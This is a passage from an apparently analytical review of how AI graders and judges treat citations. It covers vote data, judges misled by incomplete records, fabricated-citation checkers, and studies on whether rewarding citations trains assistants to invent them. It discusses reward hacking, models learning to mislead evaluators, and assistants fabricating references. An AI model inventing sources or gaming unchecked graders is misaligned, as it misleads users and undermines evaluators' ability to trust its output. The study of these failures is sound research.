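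Another possible explanation is needed for the contrast between supporting and irrelevant citations, and it may lie in who voted. SciArena's first voters were trained researchers, who are more likely to recognise a misused paper, and they voted on questions about the literature. On Search Arena, many users had less expertise and perhaps less reason to check. A user who doesn't open the links can't easily tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one.

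The search process may matter too. In SciArena both models work from the same extracts, so an extra citation doesn't mean a model searched more thoroughly. Search Arena's systems ran their own searches, so more citations could reflect a wider search and a more complete answer. For example, one of Perplexity's models won 64% of its contests with a large search setting, which produced more citations, and 58% with a medium one. The regression adjusts for each system's average strength but not for how well its search went on a particular question. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and coverage may correlate with citation count.

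Length could also contribute, because Search Arena users strongly favoured longer answers, which usually contain more cited claims, both supported and unsupported. The categories also differ. Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, which voters have more reason to dislike.

So the Search Arena votes alone don't prove that useless citations win votes. A randomised experiment makes that reading more believable, at least for the general public. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines to a representative sample of US adults, with 4,927 participants across all conditions. Participants who saw reference links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them. The effect was the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented, and it was larger among people with less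 education. The links caused the extra trust, although participants rated single answers rather than choosing between two.

Search Arena users probably gave responses some credit just for having citations, though how much is uncertain. SciArena's voters appear to have been more selective. A reward model trained on votes like Search Arena's could learn to prefer citations that don't support the claims they're attached to, even if the citations didn't cause the votes.

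### What a first citation is worth

All the answers that Hou and colleagues compared contain at least one citation, so their results can't show whether a cited answer beats an uncited one, or by how much. The effects of variety and count can't be used to estimate this difference, because adding a first citation may matter much more or much less than adding a ninth.

Only a comparison with uncited answers can settle this, and the evidence from planted citations is mixed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that judges often favoured an answer with citation-like features even when its substance was unchanged, and that added length didn't account for the full effect. The five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested instead shifted sharply against answers with planted citations. The same judge could easily favour some citations and penalise others, depending on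 how the citation looks and how well it fits the answer. It could also mark down an answer for one strange reference at the end while favouring varied sources among answers that all have citations.

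## Whether judges check the sources

Judges mark down visibly damaged reference lists, but this doesn't show that they check the works listed. Checking a source means comparing the citation with something outside the answer, such as a library catalogue, the text of the cited work or a record of later changes. Most LLM judges have none of these. In the few experiments where judges had such material or could search for it, it helped a good deal but didn't guarantee a proper check.

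### Four questions about a citation

Checking a source fully means answering four questions. The table shows how far a judge can get with each one using only the response it is grading and what it retained from training.

| Question | What settles it | What a judge can do from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | A search of a catalogue or database | Recognise well-known works |
| Are the details right? | The work's catalogue entry | Correct some details of well-known works, but not open a link |
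| Does the work support the claim? | The relevant passage | Recall the main points of well-known works, and otherwise guess from how plausible the claim is |
| Is the work still in force? | A current record of replacements, repeals or retractions | Recall changes from before its training ended |

A judge's failure to recognise a title is only weak evidence of fabrication, because the work may be obscure or newer than the training data. Models can also fail to recall facts they could easily have learned in training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access or other tools. Two LLM judges scored the free-text answers from 0 to 1 against an expert's answer. The two lowest-scoring types of short question asked who had decided a case (average 0.24) and whether a particular legal norm existed (average 0.28).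 An LLM judge needs to recall the same kind of fact when it checks legal citations from memory.

A second model's memory isn't independent of the first model's either. On the multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A judge may confirm a false citation because it shares the writer's mistake.

A pilot in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge on 24 answers, each citing a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given only the citation, it objected to all 24 answers but gave the right reason for just 11, so counting objections alone would overstate how much it knew from memory. When it also had the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards, it gave the right reason for 22.

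Automated checkers add outside evidence in stages. Shi and colleagues' system extracts the citation's details, looks them up in a memory, retrieves evidence from the web, searches scholarly sources and then makes a final judgement. Their tests cover whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

### A record with missing entries

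The main experiment in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* is about whether a cited document is still in force. It used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the researchers had an exact answer key. They drew 48 replacements from it. In one, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, a standard for sending email.

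Each question asked which document specified some technology on a given date. For every replacement, the researchers wrote one wrong answer, which cited the old RFC after its replacement. They also wrote three correct answers for comparison, which cited:

- the newer RFC, on the same date;
- the old RFC, on a date before the newer one existed;
- an older RFC from a different pair, which a newer one had updated without replacing.

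A judge that simply objects to old documents would catch the wrong answers but would also reject correct citations of older RFCs.

The researchers tested four judges: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence saying that one had replaced the other, so they usually had to infer it. A catch counted only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

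Some prompts also included a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, three of the judges caught all 48 wrong answers and Gemma caught 47. A lookup in the same record, without a language model, would have caught all 48, so this result is weak evidence about the judges' own ability.

The researchers then removed half of the record's entries, so the prompt listed 24 documents as "in force" although each had been replaced. The table shows how many of the 24 corresponding wrong answers each judge caught from the texts alone, and how many with the incomplete record presented in four ways.

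| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it still had both texts. In 75 of their 77 misses under the "in force" line, the judges passed the answer without objection.

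The researchers repeated the test with a second random choice of missing entries, half of which were also in the first. Every judge again lost catches and gained none. Over the 36 different documents in the two sets, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude.

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded" made it true, but no judge returned to its earlier level. A gap in the record was therefore enough to mislead the judges.

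Telling the judges that the record was unverified or incomplete worked much better. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of their lost catches. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude had lost only eight catches, too few for a clear result after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches.

The warning that produced this recovery also led to another kind of mistake. With the plain "in force" line, Gemini and GPT-5.5 never mistook an updated RFC for a replaced one. With the warning, they did so 6 and 8 times out of 48, respectively, the same as with no record. The record was correct about all of these RFCs, so a judge that weighed it against the texts would have had no reason to make more mistakes. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

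The judges may have noticed the conflict but had no way to report it, so in a follow-up the researchers let them give "the record and the evidence disagree" as a reason. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 wrong answers, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The lack of this option therefore explains many of the wrong answers that Gemini passed without reporting the conflict, but few of those that the other judges passed.

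The judge had some reason to trust the record, since it came from the evaluator and nothing in the original prompt suggested it was incomplete. But the result shows that developers can't assume a judge will compare two documents just because it has both.

The test was also fairly easy in that the old and new RFCs had nearly identical titles in 33 of the 48 replacements. From the texts alone, Claude caught 30 of these 33 but only 7 of the 15 with different titles, and Gemma caught 29 of the 33 and 2 of the 15. Judges could do much worse on contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original agreement.

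Results from Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, show why the test needed correct answers as well as wrong ones. The model caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers from the texts, about as many as the strongest judges. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the same documents for dates before they were replaced, so it was objecting to old documents regardless of the date in the question.

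### A checker with a search tool

A judge with a search tool can check citations without a ready-made record. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built such a checker to measure how often language models invent citations.

A program first looked up 40,840 citations in databases of academic papers, medical literature and US court cases. It classed 22% as real, 43% as fabricated and 35% as unverifiable. An LLM judge with web search then reviewed the 31,980 citations that the program had not confirmed. If the judge decided that a citation was real or fabricated, its verdict replaced the program's label. Otherwise the label stood. The judge treated a wrong year or journal as a minor error but counted a real title with another work's authors as fabricated.

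To test the checker, Naboulsi labelled 50 citations by hand without seeing its verdicts. The full checker matched 48 of the labels (96%), while the database program alone matched 23 (46%). The search step helped mostly by finding real works that the databases had missed.

The 96% accuracy is a poor measure of how well the checker detects fabrications, because 44 of the 50 citations were real. A checker that called every citation real would have scored 88%. The actual checker got only four more citations right, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

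A second sample of 150 citations deliberately included many more fabrications. On this sample the checker's accuracy was 0.719, against 0.546 for calling everything real, and this time chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The checker found 57 of the 73 citations Naboulsi had labelled fabricated, a recall of 0.781. Its precision was also 0.781, so more than one in five of the citations it flagged were not fabricated. The two samples came from different models and had very different shares of fabrications, so the drop in accuracy from 96% to 72% doesn't mean the checker got worse.

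The checker's accuracy depended on how it reached its verdict. When the judge overruled the databases and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. Its verdicts of "fabricated" were right 48 times out of 60. The checker was least accurate on citations that the databases had confirmed and the judge had never examined, where only 12 of 20 labels were right. Naboulsi therefore had the judge review 6,852 of these citations as well, which raised the measured share of answers containing a fabrication from 30.2% to 33.6%.

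The judge left 188 of the 6,852 citations undecided, at least 45 of them partly because it could not load a page due to a paywall, cookie wall or other failure. The true number is probably higher than 45, because Naboulsi counted only cases where the judge's written reasoning mentioned the obstacle. Medical citations were undecided more often (3.6%) than other academic ones (2.2%).

The checker may have had the opposite problem with court cases, missing some fabricated citations. The judge had no access to the case-law database that the program used. It settled nearly half of the legal citations after one lookup and classified 90% of those as real, but one search may confirm that a case of that name exists without confirming the volume and page in the citation.

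Naboulsi also planned a separate label for real works that don't support the claim, but the judge never used it. The judge's accuracy figures therefore don't measure whether it can detect such citations.

#### Verdicts that drifted

The checker's verdicts also shifted during the run. The table divides the 31,980 judgements into three consecutive periods. "No effort" is the share of judgements for which the judge reported no lookup.

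| Period | Citations | No effort | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

In the second period, the judge skipped its lookups more often and called more citations fabricated. Its lookup rate then recovered, but the share of citations it called fabricated stayed about 13 points above its original level. Naboulsi could not establish the cause. The citations themselves probably don't explain the shift, because the mix of models, questions and prompts hardly changed between periods.

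Naboulsi tested for drift directly by having the judge reassess 500 citations from the first two periods with identical prompts, and it changed roughly one verdict in six. It almost never switched between "real" and "fabricated". For citations from the first period, the most common change was from "unverifiable" to "fabricated", which happened 29 times, compared with 3 changes in the other direction. The judge seems to have become more likely to treat a source it couldn't trace as invented.

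Most of the tests showed no sign that the drift affected some prompts or training stages more than others, so comparisons between them are fairly safe. The absolute rates of fabrication are less reliable because they depend on when the judge was run.

All the accuracy figures also depend on one person's labels. Naboulsi labelled the citations blind, but no second annotator checked the labels, so some of the checker's apparent errors could be labelling errors.

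### Real sources that don't support the claim

The study of Colombian law shows how much a check can miss if it only confirms that a cited source exists. For 350 of the questions, Manrique and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge every numbered law, article or ruling that the 15 models cited. Of the 5,140 citations, it classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real but not supporting the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent.

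Although 46.8% of the citations were bad, an existence check would have caught only the 1.6% that did not exist, or about one bad citation in thirty. Removing those would have raised the share of correct citations from 53.2% to 54.1%.

The way laws are numbered probably explains part of this. A legal code can have hundreds of consecutively numbered articles, so a model that guesses a number will often pick a real one. An invented paper title rarely matches a real paper. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, for example, more than half of all responses were fabricated references. Checking whether a source exists is therefore much more useful for academic papers than for statutes.

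The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, an open model from Nvidia. GPT-5.4's figure needs some caution because it was also the judge and may have repeated its own mistakes when checking its citations. It did not favour itself in general, since compared with human experts, it marked its own answers down more than it did other models' answers. But that comparison used overall scores, so it doesn't rule out GPT-5.4 making the same errors about particular laws when answering and when judging.

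A legal expert and two students checked every cited norm in a sample of the answers the judge had assessed, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement, the judge had missed a bad citation that the team found, so the true error rate may be higher than the judge's figures.

The judge's 91% agreement with the team should also be compared with a baseline. Manrique and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) of 0.88, which together with the 91% implies that one of the two verdicts was much more common than the other. A judge that always gave the more common verdict would probably have agreed with the team 80% to 90% of the time. The judge's agreement is still good, but it may be only slightly better than that baseline.

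The team's check also treated wrong and invented norms as a single category, so it would not show whether the judge had mistaken some invented norms for real ones. The 1.6% therefore has less support than the 46.8%. Even if the true share of invented norms were several times higher, most of the bad citations would still be to real norms.

Unlike most judges, this one also had an expert's answer to each question, which often names the law that applies. A judge in an ordinary benchmark with open-ended questions has no such answer and would need to find and read the law itself. Even having the text may not be enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Qian and co-authors in which judges accepted claims that the passage they were given did not justify.

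### Fabricated references that reviewers missed

Human experts can open the sources, but they also miss fabricated citations. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. It found at least 100 fabricated citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

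Some of the fabrications were obvious. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another had an identifier with the letter X in place of digits. Ansari examined 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at the same conference and found that every one combined several kinds of error. He argues that reviewers missed them because such combinations can get past several quick checks at once. This may be true of the subtler cases, but placeholder names are easy to spot, so it seems likely that some reviewers never looked at the references.

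GPTZero, which produced the count, had an interest in the result because it used the analysis to promote a new citation checker. The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026) reports that the company's tool flagged citations it couldn't find online, and a person then confirmed the flags. GPTZero left out dead links, spelling mistakes and other errors that a human might make, which makes the count more cautious. But the company decided which of the remaining errors pointed to AI.

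A separate study, *GhostCite* (2026), examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and security venues and found invalid citations in 1.07% of the papers. GPTZero's figures also come to about 1%, but the two results support each other only loosely because the *GhostCite* papers date from 2020 to 2025 and an invalid citation isn't necessarily an invented one.

Neither study gives the share of fabrications that reviewers miss. GPTZero scanned only accepted papers, so its count leaves out any paper that reviewers rejected for a false reference.

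In a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 74.5% of respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), which drew on 12 interviews and a survey of 203 researchers, found that reviewers choose which citations to verify and that their practice varies by citation type.

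Selective checking can easily miss a few bad references. The papers in *GhostCite* have about 39 citations each, and the affected NeurIPS papers averaged two fabrications. If a paper has 40 references, two of them fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random has about a 24% chance of finding a fabrication. Three reviewers who each do this independently have a 56% chance between them.

A judge with a search tool could check all 40 references, but false alarms would be a serious problem. If the NeurIPS papers also had about 39 citations each, GPTZero found roughly one fabrication per 1,900 references. A checker that caught 78% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references would raise about 24 false alarms for each fabrication it found. Naboulsi measured a precision of 0.781 on a sample in which about half the citations were fabricated, so that figure would not apply to a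 conference like NeurIPS. A person would still have to confirm each flag, as GPTZero's staff did.

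## Whether rewards for citing explain invented citations in assistants

Many of the fabricated references that get past reviewers probably came from assistants asked for sources. Assistants may invent references because developers trained them with graders that rewarded citations without checking them. If so, authority bias trains models to invent sources as well as distorting their leaderboard rankings. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, but simpler explanations fit it at least as well.

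### How often assistants invent citations

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three databases. The share without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). The true fabrication rates are probably somewhat lower, because when another model searched the web for a sample of citations, it found that 71 of 75 looser matches and 8 of 75 unmatched citations were real.

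Published papers contain far fewer invented citations, presumably because authors choose most references themselves and remove some of the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references and measured how much the share with untraceable titles had risen since before language models were widely used. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.39 percentage points on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 0.27 in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91 on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. If those trends lasted to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented citations in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found a similar rise, from one in 2,828 biomedical papers containing a fabricated reference in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

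### The argument from reward

The argument has four steps:

1. Graders give higher scores to answers with citations.
2. Graders don't check whether the cited works exist.
3. Training moves a model towards the answers that graders score highly.
4. A model with no real source to offer can still earn the higher score by inventing one, so it learns to do that.

If rewards for citing lead assistants to invent citations, that would be a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced, and the goal is an answer that has real sources. There is some precedent for this. In 2024, Wen and co-authors found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to.

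A little arithmetic shows when inventing a citation pays. Suppose that a citation adds b points to an answer's score, that the grader detects an invented one with probability p, and that detection costs c points. Compared with leaving the citation out, inventing one changes the expected score by

(1 − p)b − pc

which is positive when p < b/(b + c). With a bonus of 1 point and a penalty of 4, inventing pays as long as the grader detects fewer than 20% of fabrications. If the grader never checks, it pays whenever b is positive. If the grader dislikes citations, b is negative and inventing never pays.

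A real citation earns the same bonus without the risk, so a model that knows a suitable source gains nothing by inventing one. If the argument is right, training should increase fabrication most where the model doesn't know a real source.

### Three other explanations

**Missing knowledge.** A model may invent a reference simply because it never learned the real one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining would produce such errors even if every training document were true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A base model can do the sorting if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

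err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_sort is its error rate when sorting an even mix of valid and wrong statements. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining.

For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a model missorts 20% of birthday statements, at least about 40% of the birthdays it writes must be wrong, less the small δ. No pattern lets a model work out a birthday it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least the share that appear only once in the training data.

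An obscure paper's title and authors are much like a birthday in this respect. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

Naser's audit also suggests that fabrication depends partly on how much a model has learned about the literature. In otherwise identical prompts, the models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse on recent work, which is less likely to appear in their training data. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and co-authors in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression but 28% to 29% on less well-known disorders.

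A model that doesn't know an answer may still guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess.

This differs from the argument from reward because a grader that checks every answer perfectly can still encourage guessing. The incentive is weak for academic references, though, since an invented title almost never matches a real paper, so a careful grader would give it practically no credit. But because wrong guesses aren't penalized either, training doesn't discourage them.

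Assistants may invent citations to comply with a request for sources. A model asked for two sources gives two, even if it has to invent them. In Naser's audit, models that received the same topical questions without a request for references produced no formal citations in 3,030 replies. The search software used stricter criteria for these replies than it did elsewhere, so it could have missed informal mentions, but the contrast is still very large.

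A small experiment with the open model GPT-OSS-20B provides similar evidence. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) either demanded exactly three DOIs, the identifiers of published papers, or allowed the model to give fewer and admit uncertainty. About 75% of replies contained no DOI when the model was allowed to give fewer, and 25% to 35% contained exactly three when three were required. Each condition had only 20 items, and the researchers didn't test whether the DOIs belonged to real papers.

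The explanations differ in what should reduce fabrication.

| Explanation | Why the model invents a source | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for citing | Unchecked citations raise the score | Removing the bonus or checking the citations |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the real source | Better knowledge of the literature |
| Rewarded guessing | A wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know" | Scoring wrong answers below "I don't know" |
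| Obedience | The user asked for sources | Not asking, or accepting "none" as an answer |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Obedience may even come from a reward for citing. If a grader gives full marks to any answer that contains the two citations the user requested, without looking them up, then a model that invents both is following the request and hacking the reward at the same time. Obedience is a separate explanation only if the model learned it elsewhere, for instance from worked examples or from rewards for following unrelated instructions.

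### Twelve checkpoints and 900 questions

Naboulsi tested the argument from reward in a pre-registered study of 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 about obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 about works that don't exist. Naboulsi rejected any invented work that closely resembled a real one in spelling or meaning.

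The questions were answered by twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from three model families: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Both Llama models were post-trained with a recipe called Tülu 3, whose last step rewards the model for answers that a program can verify. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after direct preference optimisation and the final release.

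Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for 43,200 answers in total. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and counted answers with no citations as clean.

On questions about obscure works, the estimated rate of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final models. The table shows where in training the change happened. The odds of fabrication are the chance that an answer is fabricated divided by the chance that it isn't. The ranges cover the three model families.

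| Stage | Odds of fabrication, relative to base | Answers with a citation | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 5–21% | 0.09–0.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 55–67% | 0.76–0.91 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 17.1 | 76–84% | 1.33–1.39 |
| Final release | 17.0 | 76–84% | 1.31–1.41 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about four-fifths of the rise, measured in log-odds. At that stage, a model imitates worked examples, and no grader scores its answers. Preference optimisation, where graders' tastes directly influence the model, raised the odds by a further factor of about 1.7.

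The table also shows that base models fabricate few citations mainly because they rarely cite anything. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a citation, compared with 76% of the final model's. Much of the rise in fabrication therefore comes from more frequent citing, and the study doesn't show that post-training made individual citations less reliable.

Post-training did not necessarily make the models less truthful in general, either. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which preference training reduced other falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

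#### The predicted pattern that didn't appear

Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, fabrication didn't rise most steeply on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably doesn't know it. The odds of fabrication grew only 9% more per stage on obscure works than on well-known ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

The study's published coefficients, averaged by its method, give a fabrication rate on well-known works of about 3% in base models and 43% in final ones. That rise of 40 percentage points is smaller than the 52-point rise on obscure works. The test registered in advance compared odds, which rose about 22-fold for well-known works and 26-fold for obscure ones, and the difference between those increases was not reliable. So whether the rise was concentrated on obscure works depends partly on the scale.

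The 43% also shows a weakness in the comparison. The questions about well-known works were meant to let a model name a real source without needing to invent one. But an answer counts as fabricated if it contains even one invented citation, so a model that correctly names a famous paper and then invents a second reference still fails. Questions about famous works may therefore have created almost as much incentive to invent citations as questions about obscure ones.

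Naboulsi also expected incentives to separate obscure works from nonexistent ones, because an honest answer differs between the two. This part of the reasoning seems weaker, since a model that has never learned about a work may be unable to tell whether it is obscure or imaginary, and a grader who doesn't check gives the same credit either way. In the data, the odds of fabrication rose more slowly for nonexistent works, perhaps because base models already fabricated more often on those questions, leaving less room for an increase.

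The missing pattern is thus some evidence against the argument from reward, but not a decisive test of it.

### What changed when the prompt asked for sources

The prompt experiment kept each model's weights fixed, so its stored knowledge was the same in every condition. The "neutral" prompt was the question alone. One of the other prompts added a request for at least two academic citations, with authors, year, title and venue. The table gives the estimated rates of fabricated answers.

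| Models | Question alone | Request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. The gap was similar in all three subjects, at 42.5 points for law and between 48 and 49 for the other two. Base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so their fall is hardly evidence that they cited more carefully.

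Asking for citations might increase fabrication just by making answers longer, with more room for references. To test this, Naboulsi used a third prompt that asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of those answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when asked for citations. Without Naboulsi's second round of checks on citations that a database had confirmed, the gap is 12.6 points, which is still clearly above zero. So asking for sources increased fabrication beyond the effect of asking for a longer answer.

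The number of citations explains a good part of that effect. Across all twelve checkpoints, answers to the citation request averaged 1.48 citations, while the long answers averaged 0.97. More citations mean more chances of an invented one. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being invented, 40% of answers with one citation would contain a fabrication, but 64% of answers with two would. When Naboulsi adjusted for citation count, the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models fell from about 102 to 9.5. This adjustment doesn't fully separate the effect of the request from that of citation count, since the request changed the count.

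The "neutral" prompt wasn't entirely neutral about sources either. About two-thirds of answers to it contained a citation, whereas Naser's models gave none when nobody asked for references. This is probably because Naboulsi's questions are about particular works, so naming one is a natural way to answer. The 34.2% figure therefore doesn't show that assistants invent sources in ordinary conversation.

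A fourth prompt told the models to say plainly if they weren't certain that a source existed. The share of answers with any citation fell to 32%, from 68% when the models got only the question, so a single sentence was enough to prevent many of the citations. Naboulsi notes that this instruction helped some checkpoints much more than others.

The results fit very well with the models simply obeying the prompt. Post-trained models learn to follow instructions, and a model told to cite when it knows no sources will make some up. Reward hacking would produce the same result, because a request for citations suggests that the reader will value them. The longer-answer prompt rules out length as the full explanation, but as Naboulsi acknowledges, it can't distinguish obedience from reward hacking.

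### Three more checkpoints

After finding no concentration on obscure works, Naboulsi discovered that the study had used only 12 of the 23 checkpoints in the registered plan. With 12, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was designed to detect, below its minimum of 80%. Naboulsi then added three checkpoints from the original list, following a rule fixed before any of the three produced an answer. They were Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

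Using fifteen checkpoints raised the chance of detecting the effect to 83%, but the predicted concentration still did not appear. The estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.93 per stage (interval 0.86 to 1.01). The null result is therefore more informative, though the problem with the well-known works remains.

The citation request's effect on post-trained models barely changed, with fabrication rising from 35.2% to 74.9%, while its effect on base models changed because of a single model.

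| Base model | Question alone | Request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

The Qwen base model behaved like a post-trained one, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. Its pretraining data may have included text that resembles instructions and answers, so it could have learned to comply with requests before any official post-training. That would be evidence for obedience over reward as the explanation for invented citations, since the model would have learned to invent them on request without a grader. But this is speculation about one model's training data.

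These are open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi planned to include closed commercial models in this comparison but did not. The fivefold range in Naser's audit shows that post-training doesn't always lead to high fabrication rates. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate, but it also gave only 3,555 citations, while most of the other models gave more than 6,800 for the same prompts. It may have been more selective about what it cited.

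### A grader that sees only the surface

Naboulsi also asked whether a grader that never checks sources would rate models higher if they fabricate more. The grader was a simple statistical model with four inputs: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, how often they contain plausible author names, and how often they contain plausible venues. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, half of them generated after post-training, then gave it 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the final model.

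The grader preferred the final model's answer in 85.8% of pairs. However, it appears to have learned to tell base answers from post-trained ones, without any votes from people or LLM judges. If so, the result shows that post-trained models from different families have similar citation habits, but not that the graders that developers use would reward those habits.

When Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the grader rewards quantity, and that plausible formatting, names and venues add almost nothing. The first claim is well supported, but the second isn't. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, presumably in most cases because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48, the grader chose the final model's answer 38 times.

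Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives (38 + 428)/904, or 51.6%. The figure is close to 50% because the grader usually had nothing to compare. The 48 pairs it could separate split 38 to 10, and chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a thousand trials. Still, 48 pairs from one family of models are very few, so the experiment barely tests whether plausible-looking citations win when the number of citations is the same.

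### How the premises hold up

Some graders favour cited answers and others don't. Users of Search Arena voted for answers with more citations, while the five LLM judges from 2026 tested by Lukassen and colleagues strongly disfavoured answers with invented ones. For those judges the bonus b was negative, so training a model on their judgments would discourage such citations. For Naboulsi's models, the relevant evidence is the preference data behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which the study didn't analyse. Preference optimisation increased the number of citations per answer by 53% to 75% in the three families, which suggests indirectly that those data favoured citing. But the increase could also have come from a preference for longer or more detailed answers, which happen to contain more citations.

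The claim that graders don't check citations has the best support, since LLM judges usually can't access the sources and human graders often don't open them. A grader may still penalise an invented reference that looks odd or doesn't fit the answer.

Training moves models towards what graders reward, but this explains only part of the rise in fabrication. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, before any grader had scored the models' own answers. Graders could have influenced this stage indirectly if the worked examples came from models that had already learned from preferences, or if developers used judges to select the examples. Imitation alone would also be enough to explain the rise, since a model trained on examples that cite works it doesn't know may learn to cite without learning about the works. Kalai and colleagues mention a related finding by Gekhman and co-authors,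 in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

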